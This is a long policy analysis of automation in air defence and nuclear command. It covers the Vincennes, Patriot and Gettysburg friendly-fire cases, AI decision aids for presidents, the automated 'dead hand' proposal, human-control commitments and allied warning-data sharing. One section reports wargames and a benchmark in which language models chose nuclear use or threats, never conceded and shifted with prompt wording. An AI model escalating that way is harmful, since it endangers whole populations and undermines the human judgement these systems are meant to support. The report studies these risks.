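On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. About seven minutes later the Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly, with data showing it climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. They believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, partly because one operator had reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft still on the ground.

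According to the investigators, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is far longer than the proposed five-second minimum, so the minimum would have made no difference. The problem was that the crew misread the altitude trend from correct data and nobody corrected the error in time. The large display in front of the captain didn't show altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, operators had to read its altitude as a number on a smaller screen and compare successive readings. The drivers in Lu and colleagues' study were slow at the same kind of judgement.

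Better software could plausibly have changed this outcome without any AI. The word "climbing" beside the aircraft's symbol would have contradicted the reports the captain was hearing, and the Navy's reviewers suggested something similar. Identification data would also have helped, because the flight had left 27 minutes late and so did not match the ship's airline timetable.

After the shootdown, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). In the 1990s its researchers built a prototype display that showed a track's history and the evidence for and against treating it as hostile. In simulated scenarios, officers who used it needed fewer conversations to clarify the situation, noticed more of the important contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are old and come from small groups of officers, but the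 task is relevant, and they suggest that showing a crew the evidence can make it more careful without slowing its defence.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

In the two friendly-fire cases of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot's software itself made the error. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed the two people aboard. The screen had shown a radar-homing missile apparently heading for the battery, and the battery's crew believed it. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because its equipment had failed.

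Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds, citing a study by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the crew had about one minute to decide. The figures are hard to reconcile unless Hawley's is the time the crew used and the board's is the time they had.

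The difference matters because the board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's path was changing, and the software would probably have reclassified it. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board also criticised the classification rules for covering radar-seeking missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might own. Narrower rules, a working transponder, better communications with other units and training in spotting false alarms might each have prevented the shot.

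After the Tornado shootdown, the Army told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. On 2 April the system classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, and that order automatically started the engagement, which killed the pilot. By Hawley's account, the director either didn't know or didn't remember that it would. More time could not have helped, because the director didn't realise that the order amounted to a decision to fire, but a clear warning on the screen or drills that included this step could have helped.

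In both cases, the software had labelled the aircraft as a missile, so the five-second proposal's exemption for incoming munitions would have applied. If the rule depends on the machine's label, it doesn't protect an aircraft that the machine mislabels as a missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries had engaged, apparently all successfully, and about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. If software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false.

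### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two interceptors at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

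The ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They mistook the jet they hit for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the area, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Navy investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

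In its public account, the Navy doesn't say how long the captain had. If he thought he faced a sea-skimming missile, he may have believed he had less than two minutes, since such a missile arrives about 105 seconds after it comes over the horizon. He actually had no deadline, because the jets were coming home. The misidentification created the time pressure, as it had on the Vincennes and in the Patriot battery.

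Much of the equipment that could have corrected the mistake wasn't working properly. The IFF system had been failing for weeks, and Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours earlier that evening. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also reports radar problems on the ship and on the aircraft that watched over the group. A new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat centre, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that its members didn't know about the IFF fault.

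That last detail matters because a fault in the IFF system changes how strongly silence suggests a missile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile, and that a working IFF system fails to get a reply from one friendly aircraft in 100. A missile never replies, so silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, from 1 to 20 to 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83 per cent. If a fault leaves half of the friendly aircraft silent, silence only doubles the odds, and the probability is about 9 per cent. An operator who had not been told of the fault could therefore reason correctly from the symbol on the screen and still reach a disastrous conclusion.

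Software without machine learning could help by showing, next to each "unknown" symbol, whether the IFF and data links are working, and by comparing each track with the carrier's list of aircraft that haven't yet landed.

The Navy put most of the blame on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", in which crew members challenge a wrong decision. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and that one officer complained of never having more than two days to practise together.

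The group also failed to stop the shooting once the mistake was known. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Supporters of human "on the loop" control assume that a supervisor can stop a machine in time, but here the supervisors took minutes to react to other people's mistake, even as the victims reported it.

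### The case for more automation

Supporters of automation can point to the same engagements. The Vincennes crew was wrong even though the machine was right. On the Gettysburg, a captain and his team convinced themselves that they were under attack when they weren't. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants scored 0.59 without help, while the AI alone would have scored 0.70. A crew that approves each shot in a fast salvo may also fall behind and let missiles through. Because no crew is perfect, the fair comparison is between the software and an unaided crew in the same raid.

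A simple inequality shows how hard it is for a human check to improve on good software. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is right, c the share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches, and w the share of right ones that the operator mistakenly rejects. Checking reduces the total number of errors only if

c × (1 − p) > w × p

If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, rejecting a recommendation without other evidence makes sense only if following a bad recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The required ratio rises to 99 when the software is right 99 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, an operator who catches 40 per cent of the bad recommendations and rejects 5 per cent of the good ones would prevent two errors in every 100 recommendations and add nearly five. With ten seconds to decide, few operators could do much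 better.

But the inequality treats every error as equally bad. Missing one missile matters less if a second battery can still hit it, whereas nobody can undo the loss of an airliner. The inequality also treats errors as unrelated. If a fault in the software or its data keeps producing the same wrong label, an operator who notices the pattern can prevent a series of mistakes with one order to hold fire. Finally, p isn't fixed. Engineers measure it in tests, and it can fall in combat, for example when an enemy feeds the software misleading signals, a risk that Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses.

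How well supervision works depends on what information the operator has that the software lacks. In 1983 Petrov had his own idea of what a first strike would look like, which the Soviet satellite system did not have. A Patriot operator watching a ballistic missile fall towards a base usually has no such extra information, so firing automatically loses little human judgement. An operator looking at an "unknown" track near a returning carrier air group may have a lot of extra information, if someone has told them which aircraft are still out. Automatic fire is hardest to defend in that case, even though the time pressure may feel just as great.

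Choosing between these positions would take trials in which crews face the same simulated raids unaided, with recommendations and with automatic fire. The organisers would have to count friendly aircraft shot down as well as missiles missed, and include broken IFF, late data and changes of shift. The published DASH results for battle managers give speeds and shares of workable plans, but don't report friendly aircraft shot down or missiles missed. The trials would have to be large, because friendly-fire rates that sound small are unacceptable when thousands of friendly aircraft are flying. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a crew and its software shoot at fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, the organisers would need about 30,000 simulated friendly approaches without the crew and software shooting at one. At two minutes each, that is about 1,000 hours of crew time, or 25 crews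 for 40 hours each.

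## Whether faster analysis gives national leaders more time

A president warned of an intercontinental missile attack has minutes to respond, while an air-defence crew has seconds. Checks, calls and briefings take up much of the missiles' flight time, and American commanders hope AI can speed them up and leave the President more time to think. Whether it does depends on which steps the software can shorten and how officials use the time it saves.

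### From the alert to the order

According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, the President joins an emergency conference call once the warning system has detected a possible attack. Senior officials on the call describe the attack, assess it and explain the options. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises but does not command. General Mark Milley, who held the post in 2021, told Congress that he was part of the "chain of communication", responsible for authenticating the President's orders and making sure that the President was "fully informed".

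An aide who stays close to the President carries the Emergency Satchel, or "football", which reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The President can choose one of these or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command to prepare another. The President gives the order using identifying codes from a card called the biscuit, and Strategic Command then prepares and launches the weapons. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, although officers who doubted its legality would probably say so and might persuade the President to change it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said that the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

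The table shows what takes time at each step. The last column is an estimate based on how the steps work, since nobody has published measurements.

| Step | What takes the time | What software could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Radar confirmation | Warheads have to climb into a radar's view | Nothing |
| Assessment | Officers compare sensor reports and intelligence | Most of the comparing |
| Conference call | Staff have to find and connect the participants | The connecting, but not waking a president |
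| Briefing | The President listens and asks questions | Preparing maps and estimates |
| Choice of option | The President weighs the consequences | Comparing options or drafting new ones |
| Order and launch | Code checks, transmission, launch crews' work | Finding a working route for the message |

According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. That falls between the 3 and 20 minutes in the earlier table of illustrative inputs. In the slower case, officials wait for radar, and the President hears of the attack 19 minutes after launch and must give an order by minute 22. If software halved the four minutes of assessment and the five of relay, the President would hear at about minute 14½ and have 7½ minutes to decide instead of 3. When officials act on satellite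 data alone, the same improvement would lengthen the President's time only from 20 minutes to 22½. Software would therefore help most when the President has the least time, but it could not shorten the ten-minute wait for radar.

### Where the deadline comes from

Minute 22 matters only because the United States keeps the option of launch under attack, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. American land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions Russia knows. A missile still in its silo when a warhead hits it is lost, so the order has to arrive early enough for crews to receive it, check it and launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

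Bombers and submarines have no such deadline. Bombers can take off early in a crisis and turn back, and submarines at sea would probably survive an attack on American territory. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned about the command system than the weapons, because a president who loses communications may be unable to order any retaliation.

American planners designed the procedure during the Cold War to deter a Soviet attack by thousands of warheads with little warning. Some analysts regard launch under attack as the main option of that period, but even then a president could have chosen to wait.

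### The argument that AI buys time

General Cotton of Strategic Command told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects his remarks and those of Air Force and Space Force officers. Major General Ty Neuman, who planned future programmes at Air Force Global Strike Command, called speed "probably the most critical thing" AI could offer.

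Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, said in the ChinaTalk podcast transcript *Nukes and AI* that quicker detection might give a president more time to decide whether to strike back at once or ride out the attack. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that leaders could use the extra time to calm a crisis.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes some tools that might do this. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other software could look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that point to a fault. Agahi considers the second use especially valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But the false alarms of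 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers and message equipment behind the sensors, so software that examined only sensor readings would have missed the problem.

Of these statements, only Cotton's gives figures for the time saved, and they concern planning. He said that if a president asked for a new plan, he would rather answer in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. During a missile attack, a plan that takes hours would come too late, so the President has to choose from the book. Software that could draft a sound alternative in two minutes would add a new choice, perhaps a smaller strike. It would also give the President another plan to read and question in the same few minutes.

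Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making" (quoted in Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Getting a decision sooner is a different goal from giving a president longer to decide, though the same software can serve either.

### What could use up the saved minutes

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that checking the software's output may take as long as the software saves. Officials cannot tell from a high accuracy rate in tests whether a particular alarm is one of the rare mistakes. Trained models also make errors that a person looking at the same data would not make, and it is often hard to find out why a model reached its answer. Since a mistake could start a nuclear war, officials would have to examine the output before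 relying on it. If the software saved 4½ minutes and officials spent three of them checking, the President would gain only 1½.

The objection that officials need time to check the output is sound for a trained model that turns a large amount of data into a single assessment. It is weaker for software that speeds up the checking, for instance by showing each sensor's readings beside the warning. Officials already have to check warnings, so only the additional checking counts against the software.

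Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time that is inherently scarce from time that people make scarce. Their example of the first is nuclear warning, because the missiles are already in flight. Their example of the second is Israel's alleged use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, based on investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Anonymous sources told the magazines that the targeting division had gone from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and that a reviewer might spend about 20 seconds on a person the software had marked. Commanders had set this pace to match the software's speed, without an incoming missile to force it.

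Time pressure in nuclear warning arguably comes from both physics and policy. Physics sets the half-hour flight, but the need to decide before the warheads land comes from the choice to keep launch under attack available. Officials could also add to the pressure. If an assessment were ready at minute 14½, staff might use the time gained for discussion, or they might ask for the President's answer at minute 17 to be on the safe side. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) describes a workshop of 30 specialists in which participants raised the second possibility, worrying that AI analysis would encourage quicker decisions and raise the tempo of a conflict. Strategic Command could guard against this by telling the President the latest moment at which an order would still work and not pressing for an answer before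 then.

Rivals' reactions can also cancel out the time that faster analysis saves. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, counts AI that tracks the other side's mobile launchers and submarines among the especially destabilising possibilities. A government that expects to lose those forces has more reason to strike first rather than wait. Beliefs can have the same effect without any new weapon. The workshop participants thought that a state might assume the worst and suppose that a rival had connected its launch system to its early warning. Each side would then plan for a faster opponent, and Washington could lose a minute saved by software because Moscow or Beijing had shortened its own procedure.

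Clear advice can also cut deliberation short. Automation bias affects presidents and their staffs as well as gun crews, and a president is less practised than any crew. Shanahan points out that AI in ordinary intelligence systems may shape what reaches a leader without anyone on the call knowing, and that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how. Neuman wants a human in the loop because data may be corrupted, but a person who sees only the software's output can't detect the corruption either. A person can provide that check only with access to evidence that did not pass through the software.

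### Warning before understanding

Leaders may not know what an event means even after a correct, early warning. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives the example of China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Neighbouring governments could detect the ships and aircraft, but the movements were consistent with a political signal, a show of force or preparations for war. AI can shorten detection and sorting to seconds. Working out intentions and talking to allies take about as long as before, so faster warning lengthens the time in which leaders know that something is happening but not what it means.

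Leaders tend to take precautions before they reach a judgement, because precautions require less certainty. The other side then has to interpret those precautions. During the false alarm of June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines within minutes. If Soviet intelligence had noticed, it might have thought the United States was preparing to attack.

RSIS proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others can see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later choices. Starting bomber engines is visible but easy to reverse. Moving the President to a safer place is fairly discreet and keeps options open. Launching a missile from a silo is visible and irreversible, creates commitments that are hard to undo, and narrows later choices. Officials can use the extra minutes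 to take reversible steps on an early, uncertain warning and leave the launch decision until they understand more. But launch under attack limits how long they can wait, because they must launch before the incoming missiles hit.

### An automated dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies start from the same shortage of time but reach the opposite conclusion. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks, March 2024), they renew a proposal they first made in 2019. A new president would review a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would then enter these choices into the warning system.

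In manual mode, the software would speed up detection and, once an attack was under way, show the President the response chosen in advance that best matched it. In automatic mode, which a president could switch on during a crisis, the software would match the incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response without further human action. The President would tell the adversary that the system was on. The Soviet Union built a system with a similar purpose, called Perimeter. According to Lowther and McGiffin, Perimeter treats a loss of contact with the leadership as a sign that an attack has killed the leaders, and launches missiles that transmit firing orders to the rest of the force.

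Supporters of automated launch argue most convincingly that presidents need practice. They write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time with warheads on the way. Choosing among scenarios in peacetime allows hours for questions. But a president could get all of that from the planning sessions alone, without giving a machine any authority to launch.

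Lowther and McGiffin would have several differently designed algorithms assess the same data, and would call in a person whenever the algorithms disagreed. They would also keep dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two different types of sensor. Agreement between algorithms is weaker protection than it appears if one event can mislead them all. Suppose that each of three algorithms raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong on the same day about once in a billion days. If one in ten of each algorithm's false alarms came from something that misled all three, such as an unusual reflection, they would all be wrong about once in 10,000 days, or every 27 years. The independent radar would then have to catch the error, because in automatic mode no person would be there to question the warning, as Petrov did when his system reported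 only five missiles.

In the matching step, the software always finds a closest scenario, even when the event resembles none of them. It might match an accidental launch of one missile to a small deliberate strike, and the system would then respond as if it were one.

Senior officers have rejected the idea of automatic launch. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Staff, said at the event TWZ covered that a human, the President, would always make the decision. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that he wants AI used throughout early warning but thinks a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He accepts that commanders and machines might make many later decisions in a nuclear war.

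### Simulated presidents and simulated crises

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, two academics who study nuclear weapons, built a virtual-reality simulation that comes closer to a real attack than a questionnaire does. A participant in a headset plays the president, learns that missiles are on their way from Russia, and has about 15 minutes to respond. Advisers present a short list of nuclear options. According to press accounts, a large majority of early participants chose one of these options instead of waiting. The participants were volunteers without a president's experience, and the simulation did not include an AI adviser. Still, the results suggest that a deadline and a ready-made menu can together strongly influence a person's choice. A decision aid that produced a clearer menu could strengthen this effect, though a menu that listed waiting as a full option might weaken it.

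In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in the leader's place. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Every game included nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing.

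The games with a deadline are the most relevant to launch under attack. Twelve games had a time limit and nine had no stated deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, when waiting meant losing. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 with one.

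Payne acknowledges that the time limits came with particular scenarios, so the scenario as well as the deadline may have changed the model's behaviour. The deadlines were also counted in turns rather than minutes, and the model could take as long as it needed within each turn. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because the simulation, to represent accidents, randomly replaced a move with a more extreme one, although the model had by then chosen a very dangerous move itself. The models were also playing leaders who wanted to win, and a model acting as an adviser might behave differently.

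In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight AI models to recommend a course of action. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, not use. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

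The models were not very consistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on a third of the questions at least two of the five differed from the most common answer. Someone who asked a question only once would not see this variation. Part of it may come from the order of the choices, which the team shuffled every time. Three of the models recommended nuclear options more often when the team added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The people who write the prompt for a decision aid could therefore influence its advice without intending to.

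Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with, so their results can't show whether a model gave bad advice. The fixed list of choices also makes the task unlike a real staff discussion. Both teams used general-purpose models that have newer successors. Neither tested software built for nuclear planning or included the person who would receive the advice. A more useful experiment would put people in a simulation like Weiner and Kütt's, give some of them an AI adviser and vary how many minutes they have. This would show whether the adviser makes people deliberate more or only start deliberating sooner.

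### Waiting instead

The workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways to create decision time, including changes in doctrine, before adopting it. The largest change available would be to stop planning for launch under attack. The President could then wait for the radar, for reports from the ground and for evidence of what had landed, and order retaliation from submarines and surviving bombers hours or days later. This would remove the deadline, whereas the software in the example above adds 4½ minutes. It would also protect against every kind of false alarm, including those that nobody has thought of, because after half an hour it would be clear that no missiles had arrived.

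Supporters of the present posture reply that an adversary might be more tempted to strike if it knew that the silo missiles would not be launched promptly. According to the Congressional Research Service, they also argue that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. This last claim relies on the judgement of advisers who have only a few minutes. It is also in slight tension with the deterrence argument, since the threat to launch promptly deters only if a president might actually do so.

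The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes that nothing obliges a president to launch on a warning. It adds that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces can withstand a first attack and that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Launch under attack remains an option, however, and presidents still face pressure to use it before it expires. A president who had decided in advance to wait would feel less of that pressure.

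Waiting means losing silo missiles, and it depends on submarines staying hidden and on orders getting through after an attack. AI that reliably found submarines would weaken the case for waiting, which is one reason Shanahan fears it, while AI that kept communications open would strengthen the case. Neuman wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the President to the forces when some routes have failed or the enemy has broken into them. He presented this as a gain in speed, but it might do more good by assuring a president that an order given the next day would still arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in the network, which is large enough for such help to be useful.

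### What the rules on human control cover

By Jensen and colleagues' count, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments differ in how far they apply to software that only advises.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review has the widest wording, promising to keep a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and assessment, so the commitment applies to decision aids. But the review doesn't define what the human has to do, and an officer who reads a machine's summary aloud on the conference call might be enough. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year. The review is policy, not law, and a later administration can replace it.

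Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle appears to rule out the automatic mode of the dead hand, unless someone argued that a president's peacetime choices counted as the human action. The section deals with carrying out a decision and does not mention early warning or advice.

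In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, called their statement "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the United States' own. He described it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement. It is not binding, and it leaves both countries free to use AI in everything that comes before the decision.

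In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight over these systems and to publish policies that confirm it. It therefore covers the systems that inform a launch decision as well as the launch order. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against this one.

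None of these texts sets a test that a warning aid must pass, such as a maximum false-alarm rate or a minimum time for the President to deliberate. The workshop participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging whether a proposed use of AI in the nuclear system is safe. As a simpler interim step, Shanahan wants officials to be required to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. A president on the conference call could then at least ask which parts of the briefing a person had checked.

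## How warning data passes between allies

Most countries within range of an enemy's missiles have no satellites that can detect a launch. On public evidence, only the United States, Russia and China operate networks of infrared warning satellites. Other countries have radars, which usually detect a ballistic missile later, so they rely on an ally for data on the first minutes of its flight. Their decision aids therefore work on data that another government has collected, processed and chosen to release.

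### Why allies depend on American satellites

By 2022, the United States had six of its current warning satellites in high orbit over the equator and further infrared sensors on satellites in elongated orbits, according to Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống*, a Vietnamese news article. A country watching only its own region could manage with fewer, but it would still need two satellites for stereo coverage, at least one spare, ground stations, and software that recognises missiles by their flames. The Star's *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) reports that exhaust temperatures vary with a rocket's fuel and design, which helps analysts identify the type. Air forces learn these signatures by watching many launches, which the United States has done for more than 50 years.

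Europe is unlikely to replace the American early-warning satellites soon. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann (2026) argues in *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine* that it cannot do so before the 2030s, and Báo Mới puts the wait at ten years or more, despite French and German trial projects. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* attributes NATO's weakness to slow, poorly connected and selectively shared data rather than a shortage of sensors. That explanation fits the drones, aircraft and radars that NATO uses to watch its eastern border, but its European members do lack the sensors to detect missile launches.

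The United States also depends on its allies for warning data. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed lists early-warning radars at Fylingdales in England and Thule in Greenland, and a relay station near Menwith Hill in England. The United States would lose part of its warning system if Britain or Denmark closed those sites. Countries that host nothing comparable, such as Ukraine, have less to bargain with.

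### What the ally receives

Allies typically learn where and when the missile was launched, which way it is heading, the time to impact and the area at risk. Operators send updates as the estimates improve. The United States can combine satellite and radar data to work out much more, including the missile's type, speed, size and highest point, as The Star explains. American officials decide how much of that to share with an ally.

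The 2011 instruction describes American ground stations abroad that could put warnings directly into the Link 16 data network. Operators also report by voice. After the first report, they call on each listener in turn, and if one doesn't answer, they say "Nothing Heard" and continue. They would normally try that listener again on another line, so a distracted or disconnected listener gets the voice report later than the others.

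Allies rarely get the raw sensor data. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lin-Greenberg explains that states prefer to share finished reports because raw files can reveal what a sensor can and cannot do. An infrared recording, for example, could show an enemy how dim a flame has to be to escape detection. States also worry about how an ally will use the data. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria.

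Withholding raw data limits what an AI aid can do. In *Coalition Air and Missile Defense*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues (2024) argue that allies should ideally share individual radar readings, because software produces fewer duplicate tracks when it merges these than when it merges finished tracks. An ally that receives only a finished satellite warning also can't check the images for glare. It can still compare the warning with its own radar, so a small state with one good radar and an American satellite feed has a form of dual phenomenology (confirmation from two kinds of sensor) as long as the feed continues.

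### NATO's shared early warning

American space operators have sent NATO a continuous feed of satellite warning data since 2012. NATO's air command at Ramstein, Germany, brings the feed into the alliance's command system and passes warnings on. Burke (2012) claimed in a US Air Force release, *AFSPC supports NATO ballistic missile defense declaration at NATO summit*, that NATO's data was as accurate and timely as the data American forces received. Burke gave no delivery times to support this, but about 1,000 American and allied personnel had used the feed in an exercise that April.

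The feed of finished warnings helped radars find missiles sooner and gave civil authorities time to respond, but it did not include satellite data good enough for aiming an interceptor. In 2012 the Air Force said it hoped to provide such data later.

NATO's arrangement for sharing warning data has a stronger political basis than most. NATO is a treaty alliance, and its leaders declared a first missile-defence capability for European territory at their Chicago summit in May 2012. But the United States still owns the data and decides what to release, and the other members do not control the satellites.

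### The link among the United States, Japan and South Korea

Before December 2023, the United States passed warnings of North Korean missiles to Japan and South Korea separately, because disputes over history had strained relations between the two. The three countries then opened a channel to share the launch site, flight path and impact point of North Korean missiles around the clock, according to Choi in *Explainer-US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time*. Defense One reported in *Missile-defense platform shows warming relations between Japan, S. Korea* (2023) that US Indo-Pacific Command led the work on the channel.

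South Korean and Japanese radars complement each other because they cover different parts of a missile's flight. By the radar-horizon formula, a radar 500 metres above sea level near Seoul could detect a missile launched near Pyongyang once it was about 600 metres high, if no hills were in the way. A radar at the same height near Tokyo could not detect it until it had climbed to about 85 kilometres, more than a minute after launch. Japanese radars on the west coast and at sea narrow the gap. If the missile comes down near Japan, Japanese radars will have the better view of the end of its flight.

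South Korea's defence minister at the time, Shin Won-sik, said that the link between South Korea, Japan and the United States would bring warnings "much faster", but he did not say by how many seconds. The three countries' defence ministers announced it as a mechanism for North Korean missiles, so a Chinese launch falls outside its stated purpose (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *United States-Japan-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement*, 2023). None of the three countries has committed to sharing raw data.

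The link rests on commitments that leaders and ministers made at meetings in 2022 and 2023, including a summit at Camp David. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, told Choi that making the mechanism permanent would help it survive changes of government in Seoul or Tokyo. That matters because South Korea came close to ending its intelligence-sharing pact with Japan in 2019. All three leaders who met at Camp David have left office, so the link now depends on governments that did not negotiate it.

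### The Gulf states and US Central Command

The Gulf arrangement relies more on people working in the same room. In January 2026 the United States and its regional partners opened an air-defence cell at Al Udeid in Qatar, inside an operations centre that already had representatives from 17 countries. Its members plan exercises, respond to emergencies and share threat warnings, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Regional Partners Open New Air Defense Operations Cell in Qatar* (2026). In 2025 the US Army opened two-country command posts with Qatar and with Bahrain.

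In the Middle East, the United States supplies data to its partners and also needs data from their sensors. Before Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly shared intelligence about Iran's plans, and Arab states also contributed radar tracking data, according to McFeely and colleagues. These states are much closer to Iran's launch sites than Israel is.

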